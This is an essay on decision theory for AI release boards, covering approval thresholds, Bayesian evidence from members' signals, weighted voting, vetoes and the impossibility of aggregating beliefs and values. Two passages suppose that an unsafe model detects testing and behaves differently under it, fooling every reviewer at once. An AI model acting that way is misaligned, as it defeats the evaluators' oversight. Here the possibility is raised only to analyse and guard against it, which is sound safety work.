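# Who should hold the final veto on an AI safety review board

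## The release decision as a committee problem

A release board reviews the evidence on a new AI model's safety and then decides whether its developer may release it, or advises on that decision. Some boards sit inside the developer's company and others outside it. Their members have different expertise, see different test results and tolerate different amounts of risk, so a board needs a rule for turning their opinions into one decision. Economists and political scientists have long studied such rules. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) traces the subject back to Condorcet, who argued more than two centuries ago that voting groups with diverse information decide better as they grow. Later economists studied the members' motives, asking whether they bother to gather evidence and whether they report it honestly.

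AI companies now face these decisions regularly. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised security concerns and that its head of safety systems thought the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

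### Two errors and a threshold

In the simplest version of the problem, a model is either safe or unsafe, and the board either releases it or holds it. The board can therefore err by releasing an unsafe model (a false release) or by holding back a safe one (a false block). Li and Suen's basic model has the same structure. In their example, a corporate board voting on a merger can rush into a bad deal or miss a good one.

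Real boards have more than two options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on models whose weights (their trained numbers) anyone can download, lists hosted access, early access for selected users, weights with safeguards, and no release of weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives this variety of release strategies as one reason deployment decisions are hard. The two-way choice still fits if the board considers one proposed form of release at a time and "safe" means safe enough in that form.

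How sure should a member be before releasing? Write $p$ for the probability that the model is safe, given everything the member knows, and count a hold as zero. A release brings a gain $g$ with probability $p$ and a loss $L$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is $pg-(1-p)L$. A member who goes by expected value releases when this is at least zero, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{L}{L+g}.$$

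The right-hand side is the member's approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety at which that member would release. With $g=1$ and $L=9$, it is 0.9. In odds (the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe), the same rule is $p/(1-p) \ge L/g$, or at least 9 to 1 in this example, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A loss of 99 times the gain gives a threshold of 0.99, and a loss of 999 times gives 0.999, so two members with nearly identical thresholds can differ tenfold in how bad they think a false release would be.

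Several fields use this formula. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) applies it to a committee voting on a policy, with a gain of $u$ from a good policy and a loss of 1 from a bad one. Reading "policy" as "model release" extends the paper, which does not mention AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the rule directly for AI deployment, from the loss from deploying an unsafe model relative to the loss from an unnecessary delay.

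Counting a hold as zero is a convention that can mislead. *The threshold model revisited* describes the medical version, in which a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient before knowing whether the patient is ill. It assigns a separate value to each of the four combinations of treatment decision and patient condition. For releases, $g$ is the value of releasing minus the value of holding if the model is safe, and $L$ is the value of holding minus the value of releasing if it is unsafe. Losses from delay are therefore part of $g$. If people can get an equivalent model elsewhere, a release adds less benefit and a hold prevents less harm, so both numbers shrink. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore recommends that a release memorandum report how likely each affected group is to get access under restriction and under release.

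A threshold of 0.9 also doesn't determine the board's ratio of unsafe releases to false blocks. Many people take Blackstone's remark that ten guilty persons should escape rather than one innocent suffer to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) rejects the belief that such a threshold produces the desired ratio of errors. The ratio depends partly on how well the jury can tell the innocent from the guilty. The same applies to a board judging models. Suppose a board with accurate estimates and a threshold of 0.9 sees only models that it rates 99% likely to be safe. It releases all of them, one in a hundred is unsafe, and it makes no false blocks. If it instead rates every model 80% likely to be safe, it blocks them all, and four in five of those blocks are false.

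As long as a safe release has some value, no finite loss from an unsafe one can raise the probability of safety required to approve a release to 1. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can never reduce the risks to precisely zero, so a member who demands certainty will block every release.

### Five members and their signals

Suppose a board has five members. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Each member receives a signal, a private piece of evidence that points to "safe" or "unsafe" and is right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. For example, one member might have run the cyber-attack tests and another might have interviewed outside testers. The signals are independent given the truth about the model, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more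 likely.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a signal on belief, and it is simplest in odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the model is safe, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is unsafe. For a "safe" signal that is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For an "unsafe" signal it is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so one signal of each kind leaves the odds unchanged. A member who has seen only one "safe" signal goes from even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and would still hold the release if the threshold is 0.9. A second "safe" signal raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, which is above the threshold.

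Someone who could see all five signals would hold these beliefs:

| "Safe" signals out of five | Odds that the model is safe | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1 to 64 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.9, that person would release on four "safe" signals and hold on three.

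Real evidence is less tidy than this example. Li and Suen let signals vary continuously in strength and point out that no voting procedure can fully reflect that strength. A yes vote from a barely persuaded member counts the same as one from a member who is certain.

An 80% signal is also strong by the standards of some AI testing. Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean red-team result provides, meaning one in which no adversarial prompt draws a harmful reply. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.3 if a bad model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable one does so half as often. By Kaur's formula, moving from even odds to 9 to 1 takes roughly 440 clean prompts if the bad model misbehaves once in a hundred, 4,400 if once in a thousand, and 44,000 if once in ten thousand. The largest suite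 Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Tests that separate good models from bad ones more sharply give much stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign is enough to move the odds from even to 9 to 1. Those percentages are hypothetical, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the real ones.

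The assumption that members err independently is probably the most generous one here. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that as members' errors approach perfect correlation, a committee of fixed size behaves increasingly like a single member, however many votes its rule requires. Five "safe" signals that all rest on one flawed test provide 4-to-1 evidence of safety, while five independent signals provide 1,024-to-1 evidence. Kaur takes seriously the possibility that a model could detect testing and behave differently under it. Such a model could fool all five members at once.

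### Why members disagree

Disagreement is easiest to resolve when it comes from different evidence. A member with a "safe" signal puts the probability of safety at 0.8, and a colleague with an "unsafe" signal puts it at 0.2, even if they started from the same beliefs and fear the same things. If they share their signals, both end up at 0.5. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) notes that some models of committee voting assume common information while others assume private signals, and that people with private signals can often talk before they choose.

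Members may also start from different prior beliefs, for instance if one presumes that most new models are dangerous. Or they may differ in their attitude to risk, so that the same probability of safety satisfies one and not the other. It can be impossible to tell these two differences apart by looking at votes. Suppose Ana starts at even odds and thinks a false release is nine times as bad as a false block. Ben thinks the two errors are equally bad, but his prior odds are 9 to 1 against safety. Ana needs a 0.9 probability of safety to approve a release and Ben needs only 0.5, yet both require evidence at least nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so they always vote alike on the same evidence. Li and Suen combine each member's prior and view of the two errors into a single number, and remark that the source of the conflict does not matter in models of this kind.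 It surely matters to a company choosing a board, because the safety record of earlier models could change Ben's prior but has little bearing on Ana's judgement of how bad a false release would be.

A member's attitude to risk combines how large a loss they expect with how much they dislike gambling. Suppose an organisation's position is worth 10 units, a safe release adds 1 and an unsafe one removes 9. A risk-neutral member, who values every unit equally, has a threshold of 0.9. A risk-averse member values each extra unit less than the one before. If the value of a position is its logarithm, a standard textbook choice, the loss weighs $\ln 10 - \ln 1 = 2.303$ and the gain weighs $\ln 11 - \ln 10 = 0.095$, so the threshold is 0.96. A risk-neutral member who thought the loss was 24 times the gain would have the same threshold. The formula therefore needs no extra term for caution, provided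 that $g$ and $L$ measure how much the outcomes matter to the member and not just their size in money or lives.

Members can also disagree about what belongs in $g$. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. An executive might count such sacrifices as a cost of holding. An outside member might ignore them, which makes $g$ smaller and the threshold higher. They have no agreed standard to appeal to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists how to apply risk acceptance criteria consistently across developers among its unsolved questions.

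Different thresholds do not mean that members will usually disagree. Li and Suen stress that everyone makes the same choice when the evidence is strong enough. If the board of five pools its signals, a member with a threshold of 0.75 and one with a threshold of 0.9 disagree only when exactly three signals are "safe".

### What "final say" can mean

"Final say" can mean several different powers, and companies can give them to different people. OpenAI, for example, divides them among an advisory group, its chief executive and its board.

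| Power | Can its holder alone bring about a release? | Can its holder alone bring about a hold? |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | No | No |
| To veto | No | Yes |
| To decide alone | Yes | Yes |
| To override | Yes, by reversing someone else's hold | Yes, by reversing someone else's release |
| To delay | No | For a limited time |

Many voting rules fit a k-of-n pattern, in which the board approves a release if at least $k$ of its $n$ members vote yes. Under unanimity ($k=n$), every member has a veto and nobody can force a release. Under a four-of-five rule, no individual has a veto, but any two members can block a release together.

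A board can also give a veto to only one member. That member still does not decide alone, because the others can refuse to release even if the veto holder votes yes. The rule is therefore not a dictatorship, which Akkar defines as a rule under which the outcome stays the same however the other members vote.

In practice, though, the difference can disappear. Li and Suen show that when members judge the same evidence, the others would approve any release that the member who is hardest to convince would approve. If that member holds the only veto, it therefore settles every case in which everyone has seen the same evidence. If someone easier to convince holds it, the members who are harder to convince would still refuse some of the releases it lets through.

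These powers also differ in when a vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how the others voted. A sole decider's vote is always pivotal, and an adviser's never is. A veto holder's vote is pivotal only when the others have supplied enough support for a release. An ordinary member's vote on the board of five, under a three-of-five rule, is pivotal when the other four split two against two. If those four voted according to their signals, the signals cancel, leaving the fifth member at even odds with only their own signal to go on. A careful member has to consider what the others must have seen for the vote to be pivotal, because in every other case it makes no difference.

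The power to override a board often covers only holds or only releases. If a chief executive can reverse holds, the board's veto is closer to strong advice. An outside body that can reverse releases has something like a veto after the fact, which may come too late for downloadable weights because nobody can recall the copies.

Delay makes sense as a separate power because a board short of its threshold can sometimes wait for more evidence before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for doctors. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats, and between them the doctor orders another test. On a release board, the power to delay is the power to insist on more testing. It differs from a veto only if the delay expires. Some delays don't require anyone to hold that power.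 Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. Delays can also carry conditions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that each release memorandum define what would reopen the decision, and suggests a fresh review after events such as new foreign weights or a material fall in the cost of running models.

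## Weighting votes by accuracy when members want the same thing

When all the members of a board have the same approval threshold, they disagree only because they have different evidence or read it with different skill. The best rule is then the one that gets the most information out of their votes. We assume for now that each member votes honestly, yes on a "safe" signal and no on an "unsafe" one. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) shows that members with common aims have good reason to vote this way under the best weighted rule, though not under every rule that gives them equal votes. This literature is mostly about juries, firms and central banks, so applying it to model releases is an extension.

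### Condorcet's theorem

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that $n$ members vote, with $n$ odd, and that each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The two answers are equally likely beforehand and the majority decides. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{h}p^h(1-p)^{n-h}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with every pair of members added and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0. When each member is right 80% of the time, $P_n$ is 0.80 for one member, 0.90 for three and 0.94 for five. With thirteen members it is more than 0.99, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

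A company can't guarantee correct decisions just by adding board members, though. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a similar theorem from engineering, which shows that a completely reliable system can be made of unreliable components. The system needs an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. Condorcet's theorem also assumes majority rule and equal votes, but a release board can choose its voting rule and how much weight each vote gets.

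### From accuracy to weight

Let member $i$ be right with probability $p_i$, whether the model is safe or unsafe. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote from that member multiplies the odds of safety by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a no vote divides the odds by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the prior odds are even and both kinds of error are equally bad, the board should release when the yes votes carry more total weight than the no votes. Nitzan and Paroush (*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, 1982) and Shapley and Grofman (*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, 1984) worked out this rule for groups of people. According to Grofman and colleagues, the same theorem had already appeared elsewhere, including in work on making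 digital systems more reliable.

The weights grow quickly as accuracy approaches 100%. A member who is right 95% of the time gets about twice the weight of one who is right 80% of the time, and about seven times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. A member who does no better than chance gets no weight.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five would be right only 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the stronger members decide alone. The weighted rule would be right 92.7% of the time. It lets the two stronger members decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decide when they don't.

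A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but the member's power over the outcome also depends on everyone else's weights. In another of their examples, three members who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time should let the third decide alone. When the first two agree, they multiply the odds that their answer is right by $1.22\times1.5=1.83$, which is less than the third member's 2.33. If the first member improves to 65%, the first two together reach 2.79 and can outvote the third, so simple majority becomes the best rule.

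The stakes come in separately. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the general rule, which allows for unequal losses and uneven priors. In the notation used here, the board should release when

$$\sum_{\text{yes}}w_i-\sum_{\text{no}}w_i\ \ge\ \log\frac{L}{g}-\log(\text{prior odds}).$$

A higher loss from a false release therefore raises the threshold for release but doesn't change the weights on the votes. This threshold, the required odds, is $L/g$ divided by the prior odds. To justify release, the votes must be at least that many times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

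Some members are better at spotting danger than at recognising safety. For example, a member might object to 95% of unsafe models and also to 40% of safe ones. A no from this member only cuts the odds that a model is safe to about 0.42 of what they were, but a yes multiplies them by 12. The general rule combines both error rates into one weight and adjusts the threshold for approval. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that the weight is zero if a member's vote is independent of whether the model is safe. A raw track record can hide this. If only one model in a hundred is unsafe, a member who approves everything is right 99% of the time but contributes no information.

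### Five equally accurate members

When members are equally accurate, their votes have equal weight and the best rule is a k-of-n rule. On the board of five with 80% signals, a threshold of 0.9 requires four yes votes, so the best rule is four of five. Unanimity is best only if the required odds are higher than the 64 to 1 that four yes votes provide and no higher than the 1,024 to 1 that five provide. With even prior odds, that means a threshold between about 0.985 and 0.999. Above that range, even five yes votes aren't enough, so the board should never release on this evidence.

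The error rates below show how much a bad choice matters. The last column gives the average loss from errors per model reviewed, assuming that half the models are unsafe, blocking a safe one counts as a loss of 1, and releasing an unsafe one counts as a loss of 9.

| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.29 |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.16 |
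| Unanimity | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.34 |
| Never release | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

Unanimity does worse here than simple majority, even though a false release is nine times as bad as a false block. Requiring four of five votes for release already prevents most false releases. Requiring all five prevents nearly all of them but blocks another 41% of the safe models.

In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) relate the best majority to the bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. On a release board, if nine in ten of the models reviewed are safe, the prior odds of 9 to 1 cancel the ninefold loss and simple majority is best. If the prior odds are even, the votes must give odds of at least 9 to 1 that the model is safe. When each of five members is right 95% of the time, three yes votes give 19 to 1, so simple majority is enough. When each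 is right 60% of the time, five yes votes give only 7.6 to 1, so the board can never reach its threshold.

If members are independent and equally accurate, the strength of a vote as evidence depends on its margin and not on the size of the board, because each no vote cancels one yes vote. With members who are right 80% of the time, a vote of 52 to 49 is in theory as strong as a vote of 4 to 1. Hardly anyone would release a possibly dangerous model on a vote of 52 to 49, and they would be right to hesitate, because 101 such members should split roughly 81 to 20. A vote that close suggests that the assumptions about their accuracy or independence are wrong.

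### One expert and four others

If the board has one expert who is right 95% of the time and four members who are each right 60% of the time, the expert's vote carries odds of 19 to 1, and the other four votes together carry odds of at most $1.5^4=5.06$ to 1. When the prior odds are even and both kinds of error are equally bad, the four can never outweigh the expert, so she should decide alone. She is then right 95% of the time, while a simple majority of the five would be right only 80% of the time.

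If the four are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous vote carries odds of $(7/3)^4=29.6$ to 1 and should overrule hers. The break-even accuracy is about 68% each. But letting them overrule her only raises the board's accuracy from 95% to 95.4%.

Return to four members at 60% and raise the threshold to 0.9, so that the required odds are 9. If the expert votes no and everyone else votes yes, the odds are $5.06/19=0.27$, far too low to release. Her no is still final. Her yes no longer is:

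| Yes votes among the other four, when the expert votes yes | Odds that the model is safe | Release at a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | No |
| 1 | 8.4 | No |
| 2 | 19 | Yes |
| 3 | 43 | Yes |
| 4 | 96 | Yes |

The expert should therefore hold a veto, and a release should also need votes from two of the other four members. Her skill hasn't changed, but higher stakes make a release harder to justify, so she can no longer approve one alone, though she can still block one. As the threshold rises further, she needs the support of three colleagues from 0.95 and all four from about 0.98, at which point every member has a veto. Above 0.99, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

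When the required odds are 1 or more, one expert can decide the outcome alone, whichever way she votes, only if her odds of being right are at least the required odds times the product of everyone else's odds. At a threshold of 0.9, the required odds are 9 and the product of the others' odds is 5.06, so she needs odds of at least $9\times5.06=45.6$, or an accuracy of 97.9%.

At a threshold of 0.9, the veto arrangement is only slightly better than the sole decider. On the measure used above, the loss per model is 0.25 when the expert decides alone and 0.23 when her veto is combined with two other votes. The gap widens as the stakes grow. If a false release is 30 times as bad as a false block, the loss is 0.78 when she decides alone, which is worse than the 0.50 from never releasing anything, and 0.41 when her veto is combined with three other votes.

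Ignoring the expert's greater accuracy is a much bigger mistake when the stakes are lower. At a threshold of 0.9, a four-of-five rule with equal votes has a loss of 0.42. Nearly three quarters of its false releases happen when the expert votes no and the four less accurate members outvote her.

### Sign-offs in series and in parallel

Companies often use a chain of sign-offs instead of a single vote. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two extreme structures. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can adopt it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

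If two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, requiring both to approve (series sign-off) releases 4% of unsafe models and blocks 36% of safe ones. Requiring only one to approve (parallel sign-off) releases 36% of unsafe models and blocks 4% of safe ones. These are the unanimity and one-of-n voting rules, so the calculation for equal members applies to both. For five members at 80% accuracy and even prior odds that a model is safe, parallel sign-off is best only if a false block is at least 64 times as bad as a false release, which is hard to imagine for a frontier model.

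The expert's veto creates a mixed structure in which a model needs both her approval and two votes from a panel of four. Adding reviewers also takes time and money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, include evaluation costs when they work out the best size for each structure and the best level of consensus for a committee.

A strict board inside each company doesn't make the whole industry strict. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* reports the same two economists' observation that a market economy loosely resembles a polyarchy of hierarchies. AI development fits that description, because the public is exposed if any one developer releases a dangerous model. Suppose ten developers have equally unsafe models and use the four-of-five rule. Each board has a 0.7% chance of releasing its model, and if their errors are independent, the chance that at least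 one does is about 6.5%. No single board can correct this by improving its own voting rule.

### When members share their mistakes

All of these figures rely on the assumption that members make mistakes independently, but members of a release board usually read the same evaluations. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) suggests that theorists may have kept the assumption partly because analyzing every kind of dependence looked hopelessly complex.

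A simple formula gives a sense of the damage. If $J$ experts give numerical estimates whose errors have correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent experts, according to earlier work described in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. The formula is about averaging estimates and doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no votes, but votes have a similar problem.

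Errors can spread when members defer to a leader. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which each member is right 60% of the time and, with probability 0.2, copies an opinion leader who is also right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, only $0.8\times0.6=48\%$ of the group votes correctly, so the majority is wrong too. The leader therefore decides every vote, and the group is right only 60% of the time, which eliminates the whole benefit that Condorcet promised.

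A flaw in the shared evidence can be worse, because it makes agreement misleading. Suppose 5% of unsafe models detect the tests and fool all five board members. In all other cases, the members are independent and right 80% of the time. Five yes votes now favor safety by 6.5 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, which isn't enough for a threshold of 0.9. Four yes votes and one no favor it by 67 to 1, because the dissent shows that the model didn't fool everyone. However accurate the members are in the other cases, a unanimous yes can never favor safety by more than 20 to 1.

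Shapley and Grofman found the same oddity in an artificial case where one of three voters is always wrong, so a unanimous group must be mistaken. Applied literally, the calculation would have the board release on four votes and hold on five. That would be a foolish rule, since members who wanted a release could arrange for one of them to object. It would be more useful to find evidence that doesn't depend on the same test. Shapley and Grofman also suggest dividing voters into blocs whose errors are related, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as one voter. On a release board, three members who rely on the same red-team report would form one bloc, and a fourth who has read only that report would add little.

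### Measuring accuracy

Weighting votes also requires someone to know how accurate each member is. Berk and Bierut (2004) note in *On the Optimality of Decisions made by Hub-and-Spokes Monetary Policy Committees* that committees setting interest rates seldom use weighted votes, even though equal votes can make their decisions much less accurate when skills differ widely. They suggest that weights may look undemocratic, and that a committee would have to quantify expertise in advance and keep adjusting the numbers. They propose that the more skilled members meet first and agree on a position, if they can, before the full committee votes by simple majority. They show that this can recover the lost accuracy without formal weights when the possible errors are equally bad.

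Interest-rate committees at least make frequent decisions, whereas a release board may see very few unsafe models. To be 95% confident that an expert catches at least 95% of them, a company would have to watch her catch 59 in a row. It would also learn little from the models it held back, because it would rarely find out whether they were dangerous. Planting flaws in test models could provide more cases, though real failures might look different.

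Grofman and colleagues propose estimating each member's accuracy, without knowing the right answers, by counting how often that member agrees with the majority. This works if members' errors are independent. If most members tend to miss the same problems, the method gives them high scores and gives a low score to a member who keeps noticing those problems. It therefore seems a very poor way to choose an expert to judge rare and serious failures.

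Fortunately, some conclusions hold without precise numbers. Keep the threshold at 0.9, the prior odds even and the other four members at 60%, and vary only the expert's accuracy:

| Expert's accuracy | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 64% to 80% | All five must vote yes |
| 80% to 90% | Expert and at least three others |
| 90% to 95.3% | Expert and at least two others |
| 95.3% to 97.9% | Expert and at least one other |
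| Above 97.9% | Expert decides alone |

If a company knows only that its expert is between 80% and 97% accurate, it can conclude that she should be the only member with a veto, but not how many supporting votes to require. To make her the sole decider, it would have to know that she is wrong at most about once in 47 cases, and few companies will have the record to establish that.

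## Combining members' beliefs and values into one judgement

Weighting votes by accuracy works when all members have the same approval threshold. On many boards, members will differ both in how likely they think a model is to be safe and in how bad they think an unsafe release would be. Can such a board still act like one rational person, who has a single probability of safety and a single view of the stakes and uses them to decide by expected value? Economists and philosophers have studied this question for groups in general, so applying their answers to release boards is an extension of their work.

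### A unanimous yes that pooling reverses

Take a board of two, and count a safe release as a gain of 1 and a hold as zero for both members.

| | Probability that the model is safe | Loss from an unsafe release | Expected value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 |
| Member B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 |
| Average of A and B | 0.7 | 2.75 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.75 = −0.125 |

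Both members want to release the model, but if the board averages their probabilities and their losses and then calculates the expected value, it blocks the release.

The pooled figure is also the average of four calculations, one for each way of pairing a member's probability with a member's loss. A's own pairing gives +0.4 and B's gives +0.25. A's probability with B's loss gives +0.85, and B's probability with A's loss gives −2. Three of the four favour release, but the fourth outweighs them, even though neither member holds that view. It still deserves attention because if A is right about the loss and B is right about the probability, releasing the model would be a terrible decision. A vote would not reveal this, since each member's own figures favour release.

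### The impossibility results

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that this kind of conflict is general. It assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, that its values depend only on the members' values, and that if all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too. It also assumes that the procedure is Pareto optimal, which means that the group never picks an option when some members judge another to be better for them and none judge it to be worse. Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four conditions, which means that the group must adopt one member's probabilities and ignore everyone else's.

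*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reaches a similar result without assuming that beliefs and values are handled separately. Mongin requires the members and the group to satisfy Savage's axioms, a standard set of rules for rational choice under which a person acts as if maximising expected utility. He also requires the group to satisfy the Pareto principle. The weak form of this principle requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. Under some technical conditions, this leaves only dictatorial rules. The strong form also requires the group to prefer an option that some members prefer and the others consider equally good. No rule then works, since even a dictatorial rule fails when the dictator is indifferent between two options and a colleague is not.

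The technical conditions describe how much the members differ, and Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* states them for a closely related model. If no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must take its values from one member. If the same is true of the members' values, allowing for changes of scale, the group must take its beliefs from one member. If both conditions hold, the group must take its beliefs and values from the same member. The condition on beliefs can hold only if there are at least as many possible states of the world as members, so a board of five would have to distinguish at least five states, not just "safe" and "unsafe". With two members, any difference in beliefs and any real difference in values are enough to meet the conditions, and A and B differ in both.

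The proof starts from a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the value the group places on each option must be a weighted sum of the values the members place on it. Suppose A and B get equal weights. Each member's expected value includes that member's probabilities, so in the state where the model is safe, the value A places on any outcome counts in proportion to 0.9 and the value B places on it counts in proportion to 0.5. In the state where the model is unsafe, the proportions are 0.1 and 0.5.

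The group therefore mixes the two members' values differently in the two states. Suppose A rates a harm at 5 and B rates it at 0.5. If the model is safe and the same harm comes about in some other way, the group counts it as $(0.9\times5+0.5\times0.5)/1.4$, or about 3.4 times the gain from a safe release. If the model is unsafe, the group counts it as $(0.1\times5+0.5\times0.5)/0.6$, or 1.25 times the gain. But an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms values an outcome the same way whatever the state of the world. The two figures can match only if A and B have the same beliefs, if they have the same values, or if one of them gets no weight, which makes the other a dictator.

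Mongin also considers the case where an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world. If this dependence is unrestricted, the paradox disappears, but the group's probabilities no longer have a definite meaning. Adding enough structure to fix the probabilities brings back dictators, at least over some of the possible states.

These theorems assume that the group must rank a very wide range of options. A board that only ever faces one release-or-hold question can easily avoid the problem by averaging the members' thresholds instead of their losses. A's threshold is 0.83 and B's is 0.33, so the average is 0.58. Their average probability is 0.7, which is higher, so the board releases. This rule never overturns a unanimous vote, because if every member's probability is above their own threshold, the average probability is above the average threshold. The result differs from the earlier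 calculation only because the rule puts A's and B's values on a different scale, which suggests that we shouldn't take the figure of −0.125 too seriously.

The problem returns when the board considers a second form of release. Suppose a staged release would bring the full gain if the model is safe and only a fifth of the loss if it is unsafe. A's threshold for it is 0.5 and B's is 0.09, with an average of 0.30. The threshold of 0.58 for full release implies that the loss from an unsafe full release is 1.4 times the gain, but the threshold of 0.30 for staged release implies that the same loss is 2.1 times the gain. The board could accept this inconsistency, though it might struggle to explain its decisions to anyone who compared them.

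### When agreement rests on different reasons

The best-known reply rejects the demand that a group respect every unanimous preference. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) calls unanimity spurious when people agree on what to do but not on their reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could get a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason either to fund the bridge or to refuse.

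*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They can't both be right, and they would not fight if their beliefs were similar. The paper also cites an example from Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but another scores higher when calculated from their average probabilities and utilities. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

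A and B are a less clear-cut case than the duellists. Both want a safe release and neither wants an unsafe one, so their aims don't conflict. But A approves only because A thinks the model is probably safe, and would reject it if A accepted B's probability. B approves because B thinks an unsafe release would do little harm. A company that learned this should settle their disagreement about the harm before relying on their two yes votes.

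A group can be rational without a dictator if the Pareto principle is restricted to certain cases. Mongin considers applying it only when members agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind their preference, which is enough to allow non-dictatorial rules. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be a weighted combination of the members' beliefs, and its values a weighted combination of their values. This permits the averaging that made the board of two block its release. Guaranteeing every member a positive weight takes further conditions.

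Averaging probabilities also makes the result depend on whether the board averages before or after it considers new evidence. Suppose A and B see a test result that is four times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. A's probability that the model is safe falls from 0.9 to 0.69 and B's from 0.5 to 0.2, so their average is now 0.45. But if the board applies Bayes' rule directly to its earlier average of 0.7, it gets 0.37. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid this by combining beliefs geometrically, which in the two-state case means taking the geometric mean of the members' odds. A's initial odds are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so the group's are 3 to 1. After the test, the group's odds are 0.75 to 1, whether the board combines the members' odds before or after updating.

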